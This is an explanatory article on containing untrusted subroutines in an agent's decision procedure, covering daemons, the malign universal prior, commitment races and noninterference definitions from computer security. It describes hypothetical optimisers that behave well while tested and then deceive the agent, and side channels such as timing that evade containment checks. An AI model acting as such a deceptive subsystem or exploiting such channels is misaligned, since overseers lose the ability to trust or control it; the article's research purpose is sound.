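# Containing subroutines in a decision procedure: approved computations, proofs of non-influence, and their limits

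## What inside a decision procedure needs to be contained?

A decision procedure is a program that takes an agent's information and returns its action. To choose the action, it runs other computations, called subroutines. These may search through plans, simulate another agent, or work out what a theory predicts for tomorrow. Containment is any arrangement that prevents or limits the effect of an untrusted subroutine on the decision. It is a topic in decision theory and in agent foundations, a field that studies what it means for an agent to reason and choose when it is part of the world it acts in. Some of the exact definitions used for containment come from computer security.

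A limited agent may need protection from parts of its own program because it has to run computations that nobody has understood in advance. Some of these may contain reasoning directed at goals other than the agent's. A programmer who wrote and understood every subroutine would have little to worry about except bugs.

### Why an agent runs what it cannot foresee

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, describes a player called Alexei who can hold an entire video game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. Which game he is playing is an empirical matter, while how a given game responds to a button is a logical fact, meaning that mathematics fixes it and anyone with the rules and enough time could derive it. Other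 logical facts include the output of any program on a given input and the trillionth digit of pi.

Real agents are smaller than the world they live in and do not know most logical facts. They learn such facts by computing. For example, the quickest way to find out what a chess program will play in some position is usually to run it. The agent's own choice is also a logical fact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. The agent does not know which one until the calculation ends, and its subroutines are steps in that calculation.

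In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor describes an extreme case in which an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the inhabitants for a design. Asking the aliens might well work better if they discover logical facts about rockets that the agent doesn't know, but the agent would then be taking advice from strangers with their own goals.

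### Solomonoff induction

An agent might simulate a civilisation deliberately, but it can also end up running strange programs just by trying to predict well. The standard model of this is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the observations. The method uses all programs at once and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain this weight with coin flips. If someone tosses a coin to choose each bit of the input to a universal computer (a machine that can run any program), the chance that the tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^-n.

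After each observation, the method multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Take a 10-bit program that gives each next bit a probability of one half, and a 13-bit program that predicts every bit correctly with certainty. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one, but this ratio halves with each observation. The two have equal weight after three observations, and after ten the longer program has 128 times the weight of the shorter one. Two programs that have agreed on everything so far keep their starting ratio, however much their future predictions differ.

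The method comes with a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in a line. Let the loss on each bit be minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. A bit predicted at one half costs 1, and a bit predicted at 1/1024 costs 10. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability from any single hypothesis with starting weight w. Taking logarithms gives

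total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w).

Against a 200-bit program, then, the mixture falls behind by at most about 200 bits, over any length of time and on any sequence.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a companion bound for sequences that a program generates deterministically. The probability that the mixture fails to assign to the correct next bit, summed over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If K is 200, the bound is about 139, which is very little for an endless run of predictions. But the bound applies to the sum. As Rathmanner and Hutter note, results of this type do not guarantee that the nth prediction taken alone is accurate, and the agent may stake everything on that prediction.

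Nobody can run the full method. Sterkenburg sets out an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for any computable predictor one can compute a sequence in which the predictor gave each successive bit a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns that sequence, although a program generates it. Real agents therefore work with a limited stock of hypotheses. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs matters much, because the guarantee on total loss needs only that each hypothesis start with some positive weight, and a different choice of universal computer changes which programs count as short. These are reasons for caution about any proposal to treat short programs as the safe ones.

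### Choosing before the information arrives

An agent that has made an observation can choose the best action given that observation, or it can follow a policy (a rule that maps possible observations to actions) that it selected as if it had not yet made the observation. The second approach is called *updateless*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes the two by whether the theory conditions on the observation when selecting an action or policy.

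A card game in Demski and Garrabrant shows how the difference can cost money. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief. If Alice draws Low and updates on her card, she shows it, because Bob then states p = 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob can reason about Alice. If she shows every Low card, he knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob states one half and she loses 25 cents either way. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a Low card and accepts the 25-cent loss, because never showing has the lower average loss.

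The information can also be logical. An agent that simulates somebody learns a logical fact, and it may respond to that fact or stick to a policy it fixed before the simulation finished. How to stick to such a policy in general is an open problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that updateless choice works when the earlier self can foresee every possibility, but an agent often computes because it cannot foresee them all.

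### Daemons and subsystem alignment

A daemon is a part of an agent that pursues goals of its own, which may conflict with the agent's. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives the usual example, natural selection. It optimised DNA for reproduction so hard that the DNA came to specify brains, which now pursue many things besides reproduction. Many writers now call an optimiser produced by another optimiser a "mesa-optimizer". In *Open question*, Paul Christiano describes the version that matters most for prediction. Someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well and gets a reasoner that predicts well because only good predictors survive the search. When conditions change, the reasoner may start choosing its predictions to serve its own interests. Christiano was "pretty convinced" that this is a real problem for Solomonoff induction and much less sure about realistic learning methods.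 He also suspected that a search for pure computational efficiency would produce no daemons, since the most efficient way to solve a problem skips any reasoning about whether to solve it.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the general problem of making sure that an agent's parts do not work against each other. They begin with a deliberately crude design in which one part forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy, while another part acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it may do better by fooling the believing part than by acting well. They grant that modeling the parts as two small agents is not very realistic.

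Ordinary problem-solving produces similar conflicts, though. An agent that builds houses may delegate the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is building stairs. It is also hard to reward a subsystem for doing a job without also rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the system that the job is done. When the agent cannot break a problem down further, it has to search a large space of programs for one that scores well. The program it selects may itself be an optimiser whose objective matches the agent's only in the cases tested. If that program also understands that it is being tested, it has a reason to score well until the test ends.

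A calculation by Demski and Garrabrant suggests that an agent cannot practically come to trust a program just by watching its output. Suppose the only requirement is that a program print 1 forever and never print 0. Among the programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest time before the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function, BB(L). An observer who cannot read the code must see that many 1s before trusting an arbitrary program of length L, and BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over the programs does not help, because BB(L) divided by the number of programs still grows faster than any computable function. Demski and Garrabrant advise that an agent with intelligent parts should not depend on outsmarting them unless it has a strong account of why it always can.

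Taylor argued in a follow-up, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, that even very efficient agents will probably have daemons and will spend resources on defence. One reader replied that a well-constructed mind would not develop them, and that the human visual system, for one, never seems to attempt a takeover. This reply is somewhat persuasive for parts with a narrow job, but much less so for a method that runs every program there is.

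### A false prediction and a true commitment

Two dangers need separating, because a defence against one of them may do nothing about the other.

Suppose that an agent tends a boiler, and that one of its hypotheses has predicted the pressure correctly for a thousand days. On the day when the agent must decide whether to open the valve, the hypothesis predicts low pressure. The pressure is in fact high, and the boiler bursts. The hypothesis describes a world with agents in it who wanted that outcome and who shaped the prediction to bring it about. This is a malign hypothesis: it predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve the goals of agents it describes. The ordinary updating rule will now cut its weight severely, a day late. (The malign prior argument is the claim that Solomonoff's mixture gives such hypotheses enough weight to matter.)

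The other danger can arise even when a subroutine's output is accurate. Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing ten dollars. Each names a demand, and if the demands total more than ten dollars, neither gets anything. A accurately simulates B and learns that B will demand nine dollars whatever A does. A's best reply is to demand one dollar. B committed to demanding nine because it expected A to simulate it and then give way. B would have earned nothing from the same commitment against an opponent that demanded five dollars without simulating it.

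Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem with the same structure, which they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code has built a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million. The researcher deploys the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that responds to its immediate situation will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher blackmails it. The researcher never deploys the virus against an agent with a fixed policy of refusal. The blackmail involves no deception. An agent that simulated the researcher in advance would learn of the threat from its own subroutine, and if it then resolved to pay, running the simulation would have caused the harm. When both sides can reason about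 each other in this way, each has a motive to commit first, which leads to a contest known as a commitment race.

### Four kinds of protection

Arbital lists conditions that would prevent daemons from arising, such as optimisation too weak to produce them or subagents that share all of the original agent's goals. An agent needs containment if it cannot establish any of these conditions and so must allow for hostile parts.

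The crudest protection is not to run the computation. If A never simulates B, A has no commitment from B to give in to. A whitelist is a list of approved computations, or a test for them, and any computation it does not approve either does not run or runs without effect. The agent loses the answers those computations would have given, and it has to judge each computation before seeing what it does.

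An agent can also run the untrusted subroutine and ignore its output. The agent then wants noninterference, meaning that its decision stays the same whatever the subroutine returns. Deciding to ignore the output is not enough, because the agent would need some assurance that the output does not affect the decision by another route.

Checking the output lets the agent keep the answer, and it works best where a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. Taylor's rocket example shows a limit. In the toy version, a design is a string of bits. It flies if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns the string into one that starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. The agent would need around 2^100 attempts to find a design that flies. The simulated civilisation starts out knowing two designs that fly, one honest and one treacherous, and it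 sends the treacherous one. The agent checks the zeros and can see that the first bit is 1, but it accepts the design because it cares more about flight than honesty and has no other design that flies. A fixed policy of refusing treacherous designs might have got it the honest one.

Finally, the agent can limit the weight of any one hypothesis. If the malign hypothesis about the boiler holds 1 per cent of the total weight, its false forecast moves the agent's probability of high pressure by at most one percentage point. Whether that is small enough depends on how much harm a burst boiler would do, and the same cap would also limit a benign hypothesis that was the only one to forecast the day correctly. Limiting weight does little to help A in the division of the ten dollars, because the hypothesis that B will demand nine is true, and A would predict less accurately if the method kept A from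 believing it.

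## How can a hypothesis mislead the agent that weighs it?

Paul Christiano set out the malign prior argument in a 2016 blog post. It concerns agents that rely on the universal prior, the usual name for the starting weights in Solomonoff's mixture. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu filled in the steps and gave rough numbers for them.

### From short programs to hostile predictions

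The shortest program for a job may do it in a roundabout way. Xu imagines a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. The language also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest version of almost any program is then exec, with each letter typed ten times, followed by the whole ordinary program in quotation marks. If the tenfold language had safeguards that the ordinary one lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

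Suppose an agent wants to predict what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the universe from its beginning. Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time, and the program for the whole universe may be the shortest, since the universe's initial conditions may be simpler than the present state of the Earth. But it must also specify where to find the keyboard, which could take many bits. Xu's last candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate this one and write down what the person types. If that universe is simple and the place where they write is easy to specify, this program could be the shortest of all.

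A very short program could simulate a universe with inhabitants. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have got it down to 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop, which Xu admits is a guess, and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Xu thinks it would take at least a megabyte to specify that someone is making an important decision with this prior on a particular universal computer. Any program that matches the agent's observations has to account for all that information somehow, so simulating the small universe adds relatively little to the program's length.

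If the inhabitants of a universe discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their actions affect the universal prior. Xu gives a human example, in which some program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Humans could choose what that program predicts by moving iron around. This program is long and has very little weight, but the inhabitants of a simpler universe could look for simpler places to write. They could then find an agent that is about to use the prior for an important decision, and write out that agent's observations. They would write the truth up to the decision, because their program would lose its weight if it made an error, and then write whatever serves their goals.

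Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one which never switches, because it contains only some physics and a rule for reading a cell. The plan to deceive comes from the inhabitants. Civilisations with different goals might not cancel each other out, because weight falls exponentially with program length and a single simple universe might dominate. Even if a hundred universes were equally simple, their civilisations could each act with a chance of 1 in 100 and mostly avoid collisions.

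The inhabitants can also concentrate their effort, since they have no reason to predict well in universes where nobody uses the prior, or where the version in use gives their own universe little weight. Xu guesses that they care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest increases their weight where they do care by about 30 to 40 bits. This is the *anthropic update*, in which the inhabitants take into account that somebody is feeding the data to a predictor. Solomonoff induction itself does not assume this.

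### What a lead of ten bits buys

A much smaller advantage is enough to do harm. Suppose that the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write, a hostile one takes 90, and the agent's observations have eliminated all others. The hostile hypothesis started with 1,024 times the weight of the true one. Both gave probability 1 to everything the agent has observed, so that ratio is unchanged even after a billion observations.

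On the decisive bit, the true hypothesis predicts 1 and the hostile one predicts 0. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 1/1,025, so the agent acts as though 0 were practically certain. The bit turns out to be 1, which permanently eliminates the hostile hypothesis and gives the mixture a log loss of log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits.

The decisive error is within the guarantee on total loss, which allows the mixture to lose up to 100 bits more than the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis has lost nothing. The mixture had already lost about 90 bits while eliminating the other hypotheses, and this error brings its total to 100. The loss is calculated the same way whatever the bit is about, even if a wrong prediction would have serious consequences.

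The hostile hypothesis could also lose its lead gradually. If it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/16 instead of zero, the mixture also gives that outcome about 1/16 and loses about 4 bits. The hostile hypothesis is still ahead by 64 to 1. A second error of the same size reduces its lead to 4 to 1, and a third puts the true hypothesis ahead.

The guarantee is very useful to an agent that makes many decisions of similar importance and learns the result of each before the next. With a limit of 100 bits, no collection of hostile hypotheses can cause more than ten errors of 10 bits each over the agent's life. Christiano's argument therefore matters mainly for important decisions without useful feedback, such as one-off or irreversible ones. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that a hostile hypothesis can also make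 false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose, and some of these are never tested. If it falsely predicts that opening a valve will burst the boiler, the agent leaves the valve shut and never learns that the prediction was wrong.

### Aiming at a prior that no program can compute

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), nostalgebraist bases an objection on the fact that no program can compute the universal prior exactly. Reasoners inside a program can compute only what programs can, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, and can at most simulate people who use a computable substitute. People who need answers in reasonable time would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything is extremely slow. The reasoners therefore have little influence on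 the practical methods whose users they can study, even though they can influence the universal prior.

The objection also concerns timing. If the substitute runs the reasoners' own universe as one of its hypotheses, their simulation of the substitute contains a copy of themselves that runs much more slowly than they do. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when somebody reads their output, that moment is long past for them, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

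One commenter replied that the reasoners may not need a detailed simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of trustworthiness the government will look for without simulating it in detail. nostalgebraist answered that approximation might change the problem completely. The reasoners' rough model of the prior contains reasoners with a still rougher model, and so on, so small errors at one level might become large ones several levels later. The first commenter thought this was unlikely to be fatal. Chess programs face a similar regress when they model an opponent who is modeling them, and some play well even if they assume random moves at the deeper levels.

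Such loops can also be modelled formally with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It randomises its answer when no definite answer would be consistent. One participant suspected that any message the reasoners sent through a prior of this kind would come out as noise. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible messages are self-consistent, the message still carries 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, and settling this part of the dispute probably requires one.

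A simpler answer is to limit the prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed, as a sane predictor, a mixture of all programs up to some fixed length that finish within some fixed time. A computer could run this mixture in principle, and it has a similar guarantee that its total loss exceeds that of any program in the mixture by at most about that program's length. Another commenter pointed out that it has the same gap. A reasoner among these programs can predict well on average, stay far below the permitted loss, and choose when to be wrong.

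The arithmetic of the 90-bit hypothesis still works if both programs finish within the time limit. The danger therefore doesn't depend on uncomputability, though nostalgebraist's objection considerably weakens the story in which distant civilisations simulate the exact prior's users. A time limit would usually exclude a program that evolves a whole universe, and a speed prior, which penalises slow programs, would give it less weight. A hostile hypothesis would then have to be a compact reasoner that reaches its conclusions without simulating everything. Nobody in these exchanges proves that such a reasoner would or would not be short enough to receive the most weight.

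### When the agent may be right to believe it

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a different reason. If the universal prior gives high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps that probability is correct and anyone in the agent's position should take it seriously. The simulators would then be part of the agent's situation, and calling their influence an attack would be misleading.

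Wyeth calls the universe of the agent Predictoria and the universe of the would-be manipulators Adversaria. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, compares the lengths of two hypotheses about where the agent's observations come from. For simplicity, both universes have the same laws of physics:

- real: laws of physics + Predictoria's starting conditions + a pointer to the agent's planet
- simulated: laws of physics + Adversaria's starting conditions + a pointer to the simulation

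The two totals could be close, because Adversaria's computers and its wish to interfere develop from its starting conditions and need no separate description. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations and each has about the same weight as the real planet, the agent should expect interference. But each simulation has that weight only if it is as easy to pick out as the real planet. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, so the trillion copies together weigh roughly as much as one copy that needs no picking out.

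Wyeth adds that the simulated hypothesis must also specify when Adversaria will intervene. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare as time goes on. Each such moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, and Predictoria should eventually conclude that nobody is going to intervene. But this could take many years, and the danger is greatest around the decisions that matter most.

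Conversations at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, led Wyeth to give up part of the original view. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data come from the sensors of something that makes predictions. Under its prior, the bits might equally record the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The true hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a thinking machine on an inhabited planet. Adversaria would simulate only decision-makers, so the hostile hypothesis needs no extra bits for most of this information. But the agent knows that it is a predictor and should not find this surprising. To that extent, the hostile hypothesis gets its weight from a mistake in the prior, and the agent's credence in it is not entirely correct.

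Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. For it to be malign, Adversaria must be simple, develop life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals. Wyeth compares the argument to proving God's existence from the fact that one is a thinking being rather than a rock, because the conclusion seems wrong, but Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than a sensible person does.

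Some commenters blame the agent's decision theory instead. An agent with a fixed policy of ignoring simulators gives them no reason to simulate it, much as a fixed refusal to pay removes the motive for blackmail. This works only if the agent can recognise the situation. Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs to model any decision, and that nothing identifies a malign hypothesis as malign, so the agent just expects most of its options to end in disaster.

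### Removing the advantage in simplicity

If the true hypothesis is at a disadvantage because it has to locate the agent, a natural fix is to remove the penalty for doing so. In a review published under Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, blames what she calls cartesianism. A cartesian agent's hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions, as if the agent stood outside the world. Each hypothesis then needs a *bridge rule*, which maps states of the physical world to the agent's observations. Malign hypotheses win because their bridge rules are simpler.

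For example, suppose the true 100-bit hypothesis consists of 60 bits of physics and a 40-bit bridge rule, and the hostile 90-bit hypothesis consists of 65 bits of physics and a 25-bit bridge rule. Without the bridge rules, the true hypothesis leads by 32 to 1 instead of trailing by 1,024 to 1.

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* is meant to do without bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations that run in it, including the agent's own program. The infra-Bayesian part lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a sequence of bits whose odd-numbered bits the agent does not understand. An ordinary Bayesian who commits to treating those bits as fair coin flips will be wrong if only a third of them are ones, but a suitable set of distributions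 includes that case. Such sets help an agent too small to have the exact truth among its hypotheses.

Kosoy claims that any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations will be vulnerable as long as it is cartesian. In her review, she supports this with a story and an informal argument, and leaves the formal analysis for later. Physicalism also does not guarantee that the true hypothesis will rank first. If the hostile universe's physics took 50 bits to describe and the true universe's took 60, the hostile hypothesis would lead by 1,024 to 1, even without bridge rules.

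A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a more modest change: letting hypotheses refer to the agent's source code in few bits. "Find the place where this program is running" then becomes a short instruction, and the true hypothesis can at least compete. Xu mentions using very precise historical data to choose the universal computer that measures description length, so that distant civilisations cannot tell which version of the prior to target. This fails if they can easily reconstruct the history or coordinate across all the versions.

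### Simulated rivals and zoo planets

Taylor's post works through several more rounds of this kind of repair. In her setup, some people want to know what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. To get the answer a year early, they give an induction program a record of past observations and have it predict the person's words. Solomonoff induction is vulnerable here because the reasoners inside its hypotheses can make the anthropic update that it cannot. The first repair is a *naturalised* inductor, which makes the update itself by reasoning about where in the universe an inductor is receiving this record.

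Aliens can exploit that question by guessing what the record will be, building many naturalised inductors, and giving each one the record followed by a message of their own. If they guess well, most inductors in the universe that have seen this record are about to see the aliens' message. The people's inductor correctly reasons that it is probably one of the aliens' copies, so it predicts the message. Taylor calls this simulation warfare. The hostile hypothesis no longer has to be simpler than the truth, because the aliens really exist and most of the copies are theirs.

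The inductor might try to discount simulations as unreal. The aliens could then populate real planets with people in conditions like those on Earth, and use tiny machines to control what the person in the sealed room says. A galaxy has many planets, so these "zoo" Earths could outnumber the natural ones.

Taylor's last repair in this series is to weight each Earth by its importance. This would favor natural Earths, which may influence a large part of the universe, over zoos, which can influence only what their keepers allow. But someone has to define importance before the inductor has learned anything about the universe. If the definition overvalues some worthless region of space, the aliens can give their zoos access to that region. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the definition right, and reports that Christiano was too.

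David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), raises the same problem without the universal prior. In his example, people ask a truthful oracle whether they will be happier in ten years if they fight an alien neighbour or give in to its demands. By any ordinary calculation, they should fight. The oracle reasons that for each real oracle facing such a question, there may be millions of simulated ones, which take little computation to run and whose owners will reward the answer they prefer. It concludes that it is probably simulated and that its likely owners have values closer to the neighbour's, so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

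Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability when the people cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. Weighted by stakes, the real case counts a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so the people should act as though they were in it. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is fairly likely to be in a short simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he would still refuse a $100 bet on seeing one, because the money would be useless if he won.

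An agent that chooses by expected value can make this correction without a separate definition of importance, as the commenter on Taylor's post observes, provided its values are right. But if the agent has to learn them by predicting what a human teacher would do, the aliens can corrupt those predictions too.

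## What does it mean for a computation to influence a decision?

An agent that suspects a subroutine of serving somebody else's goals may want to run it without letting it influence the decision. Influence is hard to define when the subroutine is deterministic. Normally, we would say that the subroutine influences the decision if the agent would have chosen differently had the subroutine returned something else. But a deterministic subroutine with a fixed input has only one possible output. If a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, it is mathematically impossible for it to have returned 5, and it is unclear what else would have been different if it had.

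A *logical counterfactual* asks what would follow if a logical fact were different. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* argues that nobody has given a good account of these, and that in a sense nobody could, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. Ordinary counterfactuals do not have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) defines them as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities and gives the example of a history in which nobody colonised the Americas, which contains no contradiction.

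Standard logic does not help determine what would happen if a program returned a different output, because in it a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this problem with a program that always returns Low, in a situation where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. An evaluator looks for the program's best option by searching for proofs that an option leads to a given payoff, starting with the highest payoff. Because the program provably never returns Medium, the evaluator can prove that if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3. The evaluator may then recommend Medium, which is worth only 2.

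### Programs without inputs

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) asks how one program can depend on another when neither has inputs. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both.

Nesov writes the whole situation as a program that calls two others, the agent and the predictor. The agent chooses, and the predictor always returns the same output, although its code may look completely different. None of these programs has an input, so nothing in the situation can vary.

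An agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000, while an agent that takes both gets $1,000 in total. An agent that holds the prediction constant while varying its choice will take both, because that looks better by $1,000 whatever the prediction is. This calculation is wrong because it compares outcomes that cannot occur, such as taking both boxes after the predictor has filled the second. Nesov warns that the mistake is even more tempting if the problem comes with a labelled input for the agent's action, because the label draws attention away from the prediction.

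Nesov's remedy is for the agent to work out the dependence by proof. It searches for a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and takes one box if it finds one. The statement about taking both boxes is then true only because its condition is false, but the agent could not know that before choosing. In reply to a reader, Nesov grants that the method would break if the agent could prove in advance that it will not take both boxes, since anything would follow from supposing that it did. He therefore adds a rule that the agent must perform any action it proves it will not perform. If the agent's logic is sound, it can never find such a proof, because it would then perform the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

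The method depends on what the agent can prove and on what it does not yet know about itself. Another reader thought the most pressing problem was handling complicated worlds, where the agent could not find the proofs in a reasonable time. A definition that does not depend on anyone's ignorance would be better for containment.

### Treating the answer as an input

Computer security offers a definition of non-influence. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a system that receives commands from several users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting all of the first group's commands would not change what the second group sees. For example, suppose a file does not exist at first, and the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with a certain user.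 The system will then always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done.

To apply this to a decision procedure, separate the procedure from the subroutine and leave a slot for the subroutine's answer. Let D be the procedure, s the answer in the slot, and x everything else the procedure uses. Noninterference is the requirement that

D(x, s) = D(x, s′) for all s and s′.

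The requirement doesn't involve anything impossible, because even if the subroutine can return only 4, anyone can replace its output with 5 and run D. The equation should also hold for every x. A procedure does not satisfy noninterference if it is unaffected by the subroutine's output on a thousand ordinary days but follows it on the day of the boiler decision.

The definition of noninterference is useful here only if the subroutine's output counts as an input to the rest of the procedure. McLean points out in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) that the original definition protects only inputs. A system that generated secret cryptographic keys from public numbers and displayed every key on a public screen would satisfy it, because the system never received a secret input. A subroutine that calculates its answer from x creates the same loophole. If x is the only input to the combined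 program, there is no s to vary, and the program passes trivially.

Four tiny procedures illustrate the definition. Each receives a bit s, which is 0 or 1. The last two columns give the most information about s, in bits, that can pass by each route. One bit of information is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Procedure | What it does | Through the action | Through the timing |
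|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Returns A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| P2 | Checks s, then returns A in either case | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| P3 | Returns A if s is 0 and B if s is 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| P4 | Waits s seconds, then returns A | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only P3 lets s influence the decision. P2 reads s and branches on it, but both branches end in the same action (the table assumes that they also take the same time). A test that looked for any use of s in the code would wrongly flag P2. Goguen and Meseguer similarly criticize methods that trace every potential flow of information, because they leave the user with many cases that cannot happen. Proving that a long program behaves like P2 is much harder than seeing it in a two-line program.

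P4 satisfies noninterference if its output is only the action, but not if the output includes the time of the action. McLean suggests treating any resource use that an observer can detect as part of what the observer sees, which would include running time. Any physical trace that a computation leaves in the machine raises the same question of whether to count it as output. The delay matters to the agent if it affects something in the world, for example if a boiler bursts while P4 is waiting.

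If x is fixed and D is deterministic, D's output can carry at most log₂ N bits of information about s, where N is the number of different outputs D can produce as s varies. Noninterference means that N is 1, so no bits pass. If the procedure uses a subroutine's million-page report only to choose among four actions, at most 2 bits get through. These limits add up over time, so twenty yes-or-no decisions can pass 20 bits, enough to select any one of about a million sequences of actions.

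A small average can be misleading. If s is 1 only once in 1,024 uses, P3 passes about 0.011 bits per use on average, but a hostile subroutine may need to influence the decision only once. The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm they can do, since one bit is enough to decide whether the agent opens the valve.

### Whether the subroutine runs at all

The equation covers only cases in which the subroutine returns an answer. For example, a procedure might return A if the subroutine has returned anything and B if it has not run. This procedure satisfies the equation because its action is A for every s, but running the subroutine still changes the action. The original definition would detect this influence, since it compares a record that contains the commands with one that does not. The simplest repair is to make "did not run" one of the possible values of s. Similarly, because the mere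 existence of a secret file can carry information, McLean treats the list of file names as another secret value.

This repair does not cover what the agent knows without running the subroutine. In the earlier example, two agents divide ten dollars, and B has committed to demanding nine. Suppose A ignores the result of its simulation of B, but guesses from B's reputation that B will demand nine, and so demands one. Because the guess is part of x, A's decision satisfies noninterference with respect to the simulation, even though B's commitment has still worked.

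Other agents may also respond to the fact that A runs a simulation. If B can see this but cannot see that A ignores the result, B may commit to demanding nine, hoping A will demand less. A still demands five, so the total exceeds ten dollars and neither gets anything. Noninterference describes only the path from the slot to A's action, which does not include B's reaction.

### Correlation without flow

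The subroutine might also be a copy of the agent's own reasoning. Suppose D ignores the slot, applies a method of reasoning R to x, and does whatever R recommends. The subroutine also applies R to x. D satisfies noninterference because changing the contents of the slot never changes the action, but the subroutine's answer always matches the action. Someone who thought A and B equally likely would gain one bit of information about what the agent will do by reading the answer, even though no information passed from the slot to the decision.

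In McLean's example from computer security, a system must copy each new piece of data into a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The public file therefore always matches what the audit file contained a moment earlier, but its contents come from the user who supplied the data, not from the audit file. McLean concludes that a breach of security requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. By this standard, a copy of the agent's reasoning in a slot that the agent ignores is harmless.

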